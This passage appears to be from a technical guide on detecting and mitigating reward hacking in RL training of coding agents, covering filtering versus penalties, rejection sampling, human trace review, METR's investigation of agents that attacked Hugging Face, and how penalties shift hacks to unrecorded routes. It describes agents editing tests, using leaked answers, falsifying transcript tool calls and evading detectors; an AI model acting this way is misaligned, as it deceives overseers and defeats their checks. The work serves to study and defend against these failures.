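In GRPO with one reward per rollout, this means the shaping doesn't change the advantages. All eight rollouts in a group start from the same issue and repository, so they share s₀, and the shaping adds the same constant to every reward. This shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Shaping can help only if the trainer assigns rewards to individual steps. Measured from turn t, the remaining shaping terms then sum to −Φ(s_t). That sum differs between turns, so it can change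 how the trainer distributes credit, but it doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

The same cancellation means potential-based shaping cannot forbid a behaviour. Suppose engineers set the potential to 0 before an agent edits a test, −1 after the edit, and 0 again when the rollout ends. With γ = 1, the agent loses 1 when it edits the test and gets 1 back at the end, so the shaping doesn't change whether editing the test is the best way to earn the outcome reward.

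Engineers could leave the final potential at −1 for any rollout that edited a test, but the loss would then remain in the agent's return, and the shaping would act as an ordinary penalty. To stop a shortcut that the outcome reward favours, a trainer needs a term such as λψ that changes the optimal policy. If the detector flags honest work as cheating, that term discourages the honest work.

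## Using the record to filter training data

Engineers use "filtering" for four operations that affect the model differently. The trainer can treat a flagged rollout as a failure by setting its reward to zero. It can calculate advantages from the whole group and then mask the flagged rollout's loss, so that its tokens add nothing to the gradient. It can drop the flagged rollout before calculating the group's average. Or it can use rejection sampling, which skips advantages and fine-tunes the model to imitate the rollouts that passed every check.

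### Four operations on one group

The table applies each operation to the leap-year group, assuming a detector that flags the three shortcuts and nothing else.

| Operation | Honest pass (2) | Shortcut (3) | Honest failure (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Reward set to zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Loss masked after the average | +0.77 | no gradient | −1.29 |
| Dropped before the average | +1.22 | no gradient | −0.82 |
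| Rejection sampling | imitated | unused | unused |

Setting the reward to zero is a penalty, the same as using λ = 1. Masking and dropping are both forms of screening. When the trainer drops the shortcuts, five rollouts remain, with a mean reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The shortcuts contribute no gradient, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages them directly.

Masking removes the same gradient but still counts the shortcuts' rewards in the mean, which raises it from 0.4 to 0.625. The higher mean lowers the advantages of honest passes and makes those of honest failures more negative. The remaining advantages add up to −2.32 instead of zero, so most of the update pushes the model away from honest attempts that failed.

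That push takes probability from one approach and moves it to the others. Suppose the model chooses between the three approaches, with a separate adjustable score for each and probabilities that match the group. With no filter, a small update makes the shortcut more likely. Masking reduces that increase to about 45% of its unfiltered size, and dropping reduces it to about 12%. Only setting the reward to zero and rejection sampling make the shortcut less likely. A real model shares its parameters across approaches, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how the shortcut can become more likely even when its own trajectories contribute no gradient.

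The operations differ more in lopsided groups. If seven rollouts fail honestly and one takes the shortcut, masking the shortcut leaves each failure with an advantage of −0.38 and no successful rollout to reinforce. Dropping the shortcut is safer because it leaves seven equal rewards and therefore no gradient. If two rollouts pass honestly and six take the shortcut, neither masking nor dropping produces a gradient. Penalizing the shortcuts by setting their rewards to zero does produce one, with advantages of +1.73 for the honest passes and −0.58 for the shortcuts.

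### Filters for validity

A validity filter checks whether a rollout is usable evidence about the policy, and would remove one whose sandbox crashed before grading. A conduct filter checks whether the agent behaved acceptably.

*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains agents through existing harnesses whose internal workings the trainer can't see. It excludes any rollout with an explicit sandbox failure, such as an HTTP error or a failed start, from both the advantage calculation and the update. Because a harness may keep writing records in the background after a request has finished, the trainer waits until the number of records has stayed the same over several checks and none are pending, up to a fixed time limit.

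Retries create a further problem because when a harness repeats a model call, the records branch into an abandoned attempt and one that continues. Song and colleagues keep the longest valid continuation in each segment between context compactions and discard the abandoned attempts. If a rollout has more than a set number of branches, they discard the whole rollout, because so many branches usually indicate repeated or failed generation.

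These rules remove some of the model's own mistakes. After a malformed tool call, OpenClaw, one of the harnesses, requests a new response, and the filter then discards the malformed one. The update therefore never directly discourages malformed calls. That may be acceptable in exchange for cleaner data, but teams using this filter should track how often the model produces malformed calls, since the outcome reward may not reflect it.

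Song and colleagues also leave subagent and compaction trajectories out of the update because the final reward doesn't measure their contributions well. A conduct filter still has to check these trajectories, because if a subagent edits a test and the solution passes, the main agent gets the reward and the update reinforces the main agent's decision to delegate the work.

Their 30-billion-parameter models gained 9.98 points with one harness and 14.81 with another on the researchers' own benchmark, and training remained stable for 200 to 400 steps. The experiments compare harnesses, algorithms and starting points, but none compares training with and without these filters, so the gains don't measure what filtering contributed.

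#### A filter that cancels a penalty

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) masks every token of an invalid rollout during training. Its agent analyses data by writing Python code and must finish by calling a function that submits its conclusions. A rollout is valid if the agent submits within the turn limit and at least one tool call succeeds. The stated purpose of masking is to stop the model from imitating its own malformed rollouts early in training. But a malformed rollout would normally score below its group's average, so masking also removes a useful signal that would discourage the model from producing more of them.

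The reward also includes a penalty for failing to submit. Every rollout that incurs it is invalid, so its own tokens are masked and the penalty can affect training only by changing the average for the rest of the group. Suppose four valid rollouts each score 0.6 and four masked ones each score −0.3, the lowest reward the system allows. If the masked rollouts count towards the average, each valid rollout gets an advantage of +1, although all four scored the same. This might help the model learn to submit, but it also reinforces whatever else those four rollouts did. If the trainer drops the invalid rollouts first, each valid one gets an advantage of zero.

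#### Keeping recoveries without teaching the error

For supervised training, Jin and colleagues generated trajectories with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They removed those with malformed calls, no submitted answer, a poor score from a model judge, or failures in more than half of the code cells. They also removed any shorter than 256 tokens or longer than 32,000. However, they kept a small share with mistakes that the agent later corrected or worked around.

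They then cut the trajectories into examples of a single step. The model sees the earlier steps as context and learns to produce the next one. They keep an example only if that next step is valid and runs correctly, but the context may contain errors. The model can then learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. A trainer could treat attempted shortcuts the same way, by leaving a denied download in the context and training only on the honest work that followed.

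Jin and colleagues tested the effect of removing training stages and reward terms, but not the filters. Without the single-step examples, the overall score fell from 73.68 to 69.34. This shows the benefit of that training stage as a whole, but not how much of the benefit came from keeping recoveries.

### What Cowork-Gym kept

*Cowork-Gym* filters trajectories on both validity and conduct. The event log must be complete, uncorrupted and free of leaked private information. A verifier checks the final workspace, the files produced and relevant parts of the interaction. The filter also compares the agent's claims of success with the observed outcome, and rejects trajectories with unsupported claims or unresolved failures. It kept 24,732 of 77,729 trajectories (31.8%).

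The trajectories that passed the filter tended to be shorter. The middle half of trajectories had 6 to 19 steps with tool calls before filtering and 6 to 16 after. The published percentages imply that about 21% of trajectories with more than 20 such steps passed, compared with about 35% of the rest. Longer trajectories may have failed more often, in which case the filter was working correctly. Even so, a model trained on the filtered data gets a smaller proportion of long examples, and the overall acceptance rate would not show this.

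No experiment measured the effect of this filter. The measurements concern the later selection stage, which keeps 70% of the trajectories that have already passed. One version scores each trajectory by its average negative log-likelihood under the model to be trained:

NLL(τ) = −(1/n) Σ log π(y_t | h_t),

where y_t is a recorded token, h_t is the interaction before it, and n is the number of scored tokens. A high value means that the trajectory would surprise the model. Within each of ten length bins, the selection keeps the middle 70% and removes the most predictable and most surprising trajectories. The table shows benchmark scores without and with this selection, on a scale of 0 to 100.

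| Model | ClawEval | PawBench | ClawMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 72.4 → 73.0 | 27.9 → 29.4 | 32.7 → 40.1 |
| 27B | 80.7 → 80.8 | 39.1 → 43.0 | 65.6 → 68.1 |
| 35B | 76.7 → 76.8 | 39.4 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 56.8 |

Every score rose, although the changes on ClawEval are small enough to be noise. The largest gain was for the 9B model on ClawMark, where training without the selection had not improved on the original model. Some valid trajectories are evidently more useful for training than others. However, the selection does not check how the agent behaved, so it would not remove a shortcut whose predictability was ordinary.

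### Filtering whole tasks

Some trainers filter tasks instead of individual rollouts. Before reinforcement learning, Jin and colleagues ran their model eight times on each task and kept the tasks it passed one to six times (pass rates between 0.1 and 0.8). In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked tasks during training by the standard deviation of their rewards and kept only the most variable. They tested this filter on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. They trained the agent with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second model to estimate expected reward. Without the filter, performance collapsed after about 100 steps. Keeping 75% of the data delayed the collapse to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided it.

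These filters select tasks where rewards differ enough between attempts for the trainer to make a useful comparison, whatever causes the difference. The leap-year group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.484, close to the maximum of 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, so the group would rank near the top even though three of its five passes are shortcuts. A task with seven honest failures and one successful shortcut has a pass rate of 0.125 and would also stay in Jin and colleagues' training set. Trainers should therefore remove attempts that use shortcuts before they measure a task's difficulty.

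### IQuest-Q1's three layers

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on a coding model, describes a conduct filter that comes after two layers of prevention. The first layer prepares the environment. Depending on the task, the engineers clean the Git history, remove files that could reveal a solution, or build a new environment with only the necessary materials. For repository bugs, they keep the history up to the commit where the task begins, so the agent can still see why a line changed. When the task is to recreate a program, the container holds only the compiled program and the documentation.

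The second layer restricts network access during the rollout or intercepts tool calls before they run, using rules the engineers wrote after observing earlier hacks. When it blocks an action, the agent receives an explicit message and can continue. Like harness logging, interception covers only the tool call, not what a script does once it has started.

The third layer audits the finished trajectory. Rules and a model judge with a rubric check the commands, tool outputs and submitted solution for signs that the agent retrieved a leaked fix, read hidden tests or changed the evaluation scripts. The trainer excludes confirmed hacks, and engineers can send suspicious cases for review. Engineers also use the detected cases to improve the environment and the blocking rules, so that fewer hacks reach the filter in later runs.

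*IQuest-Q1* separates faults by cause before the update. The trainer keeps errors that the policy caused, masks environment or harness faults unrelated to the policy, and does not use samples with a faulty evaluator. An agent can cause what looks like an infrastructure fault, for instance by filling the disk, and if the trainer excludes every crashed rollout, the update never discourages that action. When a model diagnoses the fault, its diagnosis can affect training only if there is evidence for it in the execution record.

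A sound record can also be turned into a faulty training example. An agent built on IQuest-Q1 investigated why the model had made 35 tool-call errors in one long task. It traced part of the problem to preprocessing software that had introduced mismatches between the tool definitions and the call parameters in training examples. A validity filter therefore needs to check examples again after conversion to the training format.

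The report gives benchmark scores for the finished model but does not compare results with and without the three layers. It also describes penalties for reward hacking, so the scores cannot separate their effect from that of the exclusions.

### What rejection sampling trains on

Rejection sampling trains the model on its own behaviour, conditioned on acceptance. If π(τ | x) is the probability that the model produces trajectory τ on task x, and a(τ) is 1 for an accepted trajectory and 0 otherwise, the training examples for that task follow the distribution

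q(τ | x) = π(τ | x) a(τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the probability that a rollout on the task is accepted. Two trajectories that both pass the filter keep the same relative frequency as before. If the model produces a surviving hack twice as often as an honest solution, the training data will contain the hack twice as often too.

Tasks also contribute unequal numbers of examples. If the trainer runs eight rollouts per task and keeps every accepted one, an easy task may supply eight examples and a difficult task one or none. Capping the examples per task reduces this imbalance, but tasks with no accepted rollouts still have no examples.

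To see what the filter achieves, suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 rollouts from the base-rate calculation pass the tests, including all 200 hacks. The detector catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the honest passes.

| | All rollouts | Passed the tests | Passed and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 9,800 | 2,800 | 2,660 |
| Share of hacks | 2.0% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

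Selecting only by test results more than triples the share of hacks. The detector then reduces that share to 0.7%, but it also removes 140, or 5%, of the honest passes.

Removing visible hacks from the training data may not remove the tendency behind them. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a forum post, raises this concern about distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. It cites results on subliminal learning, where a model picks up traits that its training examples do not visibly express. The post suggests that a tendency to hack might transfer in the same way, particularly between models with the same base. This possibility is a reason to test the trained model's behaviour, but it is not evidence that filtering fails.

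### How later rounds can amplify what survives

Teams often repeat rejection sampling by training on the accepted rollouts, generating new ones with the updated model and filtering again. What happens to hacks that pass the filter depends on why the detector missed them.

In one case, the detector has a 10% chance of missing each hack, regardless of its kind. In the other, it always catches the common kind of hack (180 of the 200) and never catches the remaining kind. Both cases leave 20 hacks after the first round. Suppose that each round uses new tasks, hacks always pass the tests, honest attempts still pass 28.6% of the time, and the new model hacks as often as its training data did.

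| Round | Share of hacks, random misses | Share of hacks, one kind never caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

An honest attempt has a 27% chance of passing both the tests and the detector. If the detector misses a random 10% of hacks, each hack is less likely to survive than an honest attempt, so hacks become rarer. If the detector never catches one kind of hack, that kind always survives, and its odds relative to honest work rise by a factor of 3.7 each round. The detector's recall was 90% in the first round in both cases, so the team could not detect the problem from that figure alone.

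The share of hacks would grow more slowly if training also made honest attempts more successful, as it should. If the pass rate of honest attempts rose to 60% after the first round, hacks would make up just under 7% of the accepted data in the fifth round. Difficult new tasks would keep that pass rate down, and the share of hacks would grow faster again.

These figures come from arithmetic rather than experiments, but *RAGEN* reports a related process in reinforcement learning. Early in training on a simple choice between two options, the agents reasoned in varied ways. Later they repeated fixed phrases and their performance fell. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap" and suggest that training reinforced too strongly the reasoning shortcuts that earned reward locally. The parallel is limited because the shortcuts were repetitive reasoning, not reward hacks, and the models were small.

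False positives can remove a legitimate skill by the same process. Suppose 200 of the 2,800 honest passes install a package, and the detector wrongly flags 130 of them but only 10 of the other 2,600. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but package installs drop from 7.1% of honest passes to 2.6% of the accepted ones. If the error rates stay the same and the model can solve the tasks with or without installing a package, the share falls to 0.9% in the second round and 0.3% in the third. On tasks that require a package, the filter instead removes most of the successful examples. Engineers can catch both problems by comparing the actions and task types in the accepted data with those in all passing rollouts.

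### Choosing between a filter and a penalty

When a detector wrongly flags honest work, filtering only removes a good example from the training data, whereas a penalty can train the model to avoid such work. Filtering is therefore the better choice when the detector's false-positive rate is high or uncertain, provided that its false positives aren't concentrated in one skill.

Rejection sampling can also allow more thorough checks. The forum post argues that distillation needs far fewer samples than reinforcement learning, so a team can check each one more carefully. A slow judge or a person could examine every example in a small supervised dataset, but a penalty requires judging every rollout in the group.

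Penalties work better than filters when the model already tends to take a shortcut. A filter doesn't directly discourage the shortcut, and it leaves little to train on when most passing rollouts take it. A penalty can use those rollouts as negative examples. HACKTRACE's results show that a large enough penalty can nearly eliminate a common shortcut when the detector remains accurate.

Neither method deals with a hack that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches only two of the three shortcuts in the leap-year group. The missed shortcut gets an advantage of +1.00 if the trainer drops those two, or +1.12 if it instead penalises them with λ = 2. With no detector, it would have received only +0.77, so dropping or penalising the other two makes the trainer reinforce the missed one more strongly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*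 (2026) found that models trained with straightforward penalties learned to evade the detector.

A trainer can drop some rollouts and penalize others, depending on the verdict. Rollouts with infrastructure faults should be dropped before computing the average, because the policy has nothing to learn from them. Dropping is also the cautious choice for a suspected hack while a reviewer checks the evidence. A penalty is easier to justify when the record directly shows the violation, such as a write to a test file that the agent was told not to change.

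## Human review of recorded trajectories

In the earlier example of 10,000 rollouts, the detector flagged 670, of which 180 were hacks. Someone has to read all 670 to find the hacks. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people took just under four minutes to judge one run of a web-browsing agent. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 42 hours to read 670 rollouts, and an 83-turn coding rollout may well take longer. People in the study also missed many errors, so a team can't assume a single reading is correct.

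### How accurately people read agent traces

In their main experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge eight answers each, half of them wrong. For four answers, participants saw the agent's steps, its commentary and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

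| Measure | Ordinary trace | With checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the paper's averages. With the checklist, participants caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but they did not catch more of them, and they were more confident in their judgments when they missed one. With 12 participants, the size of these differences is uncertain.

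Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist, although the tasks also differed. A reviewer looking for reward hacking faces the same difficulty, because a rollout can contain a long stretch of sound work before the shortcut.

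Two other studies report larger gains from better displays. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time. Their display reduced the average time per question from 145 to 90 seconds and raised accuracy from 80 to 93%, though one participant's score of 50% with the older display accounts for part of the accuracy gain. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 20 people on excerpts from ten coding sessions. Accuracy rose from 76% with plain logs to 95% with a diagram of the run, and the time per question fell from 100 to 44 seconds.

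In both studies, the questions told people what to look for. A reviewer doesn't know whether a rollout contains a hack, let alone where, so the Grunde-McLaughlin experiment is closer to this task, and its results are less encouraging. None of the three studies asked people to identify reward hacking. In everyday work, developers may not read whole traces. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as mostly spot checks and rules of thumb.

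### What the reviewer sees first

The first screen should let a reviewer compare the outcome with the evidence before reading the agent's explanation. For the leap-year rollout, it could contain four lines.

| Item | Leap-year rollout |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 tests passed, reward 1 |
| Flag | Write to a test file (event 6) |
| File differences | One line of `tests/test_dates.py`, no source files |
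| Capture gap | Content of event 6 not recorded |

These lines show that the agent changed the test but not the function. The reviewer needs a timeline below them in which each entry opens the raw event. Selecting an event should highlight its parent events.

Long runs also need some grouping. In a user study of *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing research agents, runs lasted 84 minutes on average and left about 170 artefacts each. The tool gives each step a card describing what the agent did and which artefacts it used or produced.

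A summary written by the agent or another model should be clearly labeled and come after the recorded evidence. The 12 coding-agent users whom Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed doubted agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. In the checklist experiment, the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence. A training team can instead fill in the checklist from recorded events and mark an item "unknown" when the relevant channel has a gap.

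### Verdicts and disagreements

Reviewers need more choices than "hack" and "not a hack", because different findings call for different responses.

| Verdict | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Effective hack | The shortcut could have changed the reward | Close the loophole, penalise or drop the rollout |
| Attempted hack | The agent tried a shortcut that could not have changed the reward | Label it as an attempt, consider a penalty |
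| Legitimate | The task permits the behaviour | Remove the flag, narrow the rule |
| Faulty task | The tests or environment prevented a fair attempt | Repair the task, drop its rollouts |
| Insufficient evidence | The record cannot settle the question | Drop the rollout, repair the recording |

Reviewers who can answer "insufficient information" don't have to guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues planned to classify every answer in their second study as correct or incorrect, but realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid judgement for several. Teams should report how often reviewers use this verdict, because if unclear cases are more likely than others to be hacks, leaving them out makes hacking look rarer than it is.

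Reviewers also need to be able to label a flagged rollout "legitimate". *TRACEGRAPH* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar steps from many attempts at the same task and marked groups as "trap" regions if the attempts that passed through them were mostly unsuccessful. Human annotators examined 50 of these regions and judged 36% to be exploration and 16% to be productive progress. A statistical flag like this can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong.

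To measure consistency, a second reviewer should judge some of the same rollouts without seeing the flags or the first verdict. Both reviewers should cite the events that support their decision. If they disagree about what happened, a third person can check those events, and if the events don't settle it, the verdict is "insufficient evidence". If they disagree about whether the task permits an action, the record can't settle it, so whoever is responsible for the task has to clarify the written rule, and reviewers then recheck earlier cases against it. Reviewers should have written rules before they start, because participants in the Grunde-McLaughlin studies often changed their idea of a correct result as they worked.

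The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can look impressive when hacks are rare. If each reviewer marks a random 2% of rollouts as hacks, they will agree on 96% of rollouts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With 98% observed agreement in this example, κ is only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

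### Why reviewers also need unflagged rollouts

Reading the flagged rollouts tells a team how many flags are correct, but nothing about the hacks that the detector missed. In the example, 20 hacks remain among the 9,330 unflagged rollouts. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 20/9,330)^300 ≈ 0.47.

By the same formula, a 95% chance would require about 1,400 rollouts. A sample of 300 is therefore likely to miss a rare hack, but it can still put an upper limit on how common hacks are. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), so finding no hacks in 300 rollouts means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 1%.

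Even if reviewers find no hacks in the sample, the detector might have missed 93 hacks, which is 1% of the 9,330 rollouts. It would then have caught only 180 of 273 hacks, a recall of 66% instead of the actual 90%.

A team can improve its chances of finding a hack by sampling more heavily where hacks are likely. In the filtering example, every hack passed the tests, so the team could sample from the 2,680 unflagged rollouts that passed. A random sample of 300 of these would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the 20 hacks. This sample would leave out failed attempts at a shortcut, so the team should add a smaller sample of failing rollouts. Both samples have to be random, because a keyword search for suspicious rollouts can miss the same hacks as the detector.

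These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every hack they read. If they recognised only 13 in 24, the rate at which participants caught wrong answers in the checklist experiment, the chance of finding a hack in the first sample of 300 would fall from 47% to 29%. If reviewers found no hacks in that sample, the upper limit on the true rate would then be about 1.8%. Teams can estimate their own reviewers' catch rate by mixing known hacks into the queue without identifying them.

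### From a finding to a change in training

If a reviewer confirms that the agent edited the leap-year test, the engineers can change the environment so that the grader restores the official test. They can also add a rule that flags any test run using a test file the agent wrote, then run it on stored records to find earlier cases and correct their labels. Corrected labels improve the next detector and the next training set, but they don't reverse updates the trainer has already made. If those updates reinforced the hack often, the team may have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

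Review sometimes shows that an existing filter is too broad. *SearchArt* (2026), a Huawei Cloud report on training web-search agents, describes rollouts that exceeded the context limit before the agent answered. Analysis of the trajectories traced many of these failures to repetitive searches that found little. The team then penalised redundant and unproductive tool use instead of masking every overlong rollout, so the model could keep learning from long rollouts that contained useful work.

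The same report describes a procedure for updating a model judge when someone finds a new hack. The judge follows a document called the Audit Skill, which contains criteria, known failure patterns, decision rules and examples. After each experiment, the system adds newly found hacks and judging errors to this document. It then tests the revised version on a frozen set of previously resolved failures, a set of hacks written by people or language models, and a set of normal trajectories.

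The system accepts the update only if the judge meets four conditions:

- It catches at least 95% of the hacks.
- It wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the normal trajectories.
- Its macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, is above 90%.
- Its performance is no more than one percentage point worse than that of the latest stable version.

If the update fails, the system restores the previous version, revises the update using the cases it got wrong, and tests it again.

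The frozen set guards against an update that fixes one error but brings back another. However, most flags from a judge that only just passes these tests would still be wrong if hacks were as rare as in the 10,000-rollout example. By the rule of three, the test set would also need about 60 normal trajectories, with none of them flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the judge's false-positive rate is below 5%. The tests contain only hacks that someone has already found or imagined, so the team still needs random samples of unflagged rollouts to find new ones.

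### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did from the records they left. The incident happened in an evaluation, not in training, but it shows how hard it is to review the behaviour of so many agents.

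Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Because the agents' work was spread over many trajectories, the reviewers traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

**The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete.** OpenAI initially supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested this selection by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the authors for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

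OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them and linked six more to a probable source. It estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing because containers reset or transcripts ended early.

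Reviewers of the larger collection also discovered that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contain such calls. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A separate log that the agent cannot alter can expose this kind of falsification.

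The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as in the output of a command. When it tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Recording a time for every event would have made these estimates unnecessary.

METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent about $400,000 in API credits. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers could only spot-check. One agent initially left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking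 description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the reviewers.

METR believes that a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that people could not have read so much material in six days. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or how to correct it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including of whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, could take weeks or months.

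## Why measuring part of the behaviour invites reward hacking

A penalty can discourage only behaviour that affects the detector's score. Write o(τ) for the recorded part of a trajectory τ. If the detector reads only the record, the penalised reward R − λψ becomes

R(τ) − λψ(o(τ)).

Suppose two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, leave the same record. Their penalties are equal, so their rewards differ by

R(τ₁) − R(τ₂),

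whatever the penalty weight λ. Training favours the trajectory with the higher outcome reward, however the agent earned it. A larger penalty doesn't help, and neither does a better detector, because any detector that reads only this record has to treat the two trajectories alike.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild case in the researchers' own trainer. A parser turned the model's text into structured tool calls and repaired some malformed ones. The trainer gave no reward to rollouts with invalid calls, but it checked only the parsed versions, so a repaired call looked the same as a correct one. This check let through six of the 13 malformed turns the researchers tried. Training plateaued at 74.5% and then began to collapse, with formatting problems. A run that also checked the raw text did not collapse.

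### A leaked answer with two routes

In an invented example, an agent can get a leaked answer by downloading it or by reading a local copy. The trainer records network connections but not file reads, and no rollout uses both routes. Engineers then penalise the downloads.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Network route (recorded) | 20% | 1% |
| Local file (unrecorded) | 5% | 22% |
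| Measured rate | 20% | 1% |
| True rate | 25% | 23% |

The measured rate falls by 95% and the true rate by 8%. The detector's recall drops from 80% (20 of 25) to about 4% (1 of 23), even though the detector is unchanged.

Displacement alone would have raised use of the local file only to about 6%, assuming the rollouts that stopped downloading had spread across the other approaches in their existing proportions. The rest of the increase comes from the update, which reinforces using the local file because doing so earns the reward more reliably than honest work does.

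*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in Qwen3-8B trained on arithmetic puzzles. The model returned both a solution and the function that tested it. The detector caught the model when it replaced the test with one that always passes, but not when it removed the rule against using a number twice. Before reinforcement learning, these hacks appeared in 2.0% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively. With a penalty for detected hacks, the detectable hack disappeared, so an engineer relying on the detector would have concluded that the model had stopped hacking, but it removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

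### What the argument needs

The shift happens only if an unrecorded route works, and coding environments often contain several such routes. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied an implementation from a build directory or recovered the target code from a parallel source directory. *AuraForge* (2026) reports that agents recovered a package from installed copies, including one in their own harness's Python environment.

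The agent also has to find the route while exploring, because the update can reinforce only what appears in a rollout. If 5% of rollouts use the route, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one example. If 0.1% use it, fewer than 1% of groups contain one, but a run with 10,000 groups would still include about 80 that do. In the earlier GRPO calculations, a rare pass among failures got a very large advantage.

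Finally, the route must not lower the expected reward more than honest work does, for example by using up turns or risking failure. Ward and colleagues built a toy task in which a small model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The detector missed only "indeed". Switching words did not lower the expected reward, and under a penalty the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that when a trainer combines two reward channels symmetrically, the policy collapses onto the easier one, which in its experiments was never correctness.

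### Incentives when some tasks are unmeasured

Economists have studied this problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such pay schemes expect teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, because the tests measure only basic skills.

In their model, an employer chooses how much to pay for each unit of measured performance, and the worker decides how to divide their effort. If the worker is indifferent to risk, and would put some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

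α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best pay rate for the measured task is 0.5. If B₂ is 2 instead, the best rate is zero. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above 1. Rewarding the measured task therefore does harm only when effort on it makes effort on the unmeasured task more costly.

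Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and the two tasks compete fully for the worker's attention. Their result assumes that people will do some work without an incentive. The nearest equivalent in training is to give every rollout the same reward, which leaves the model unchanged.

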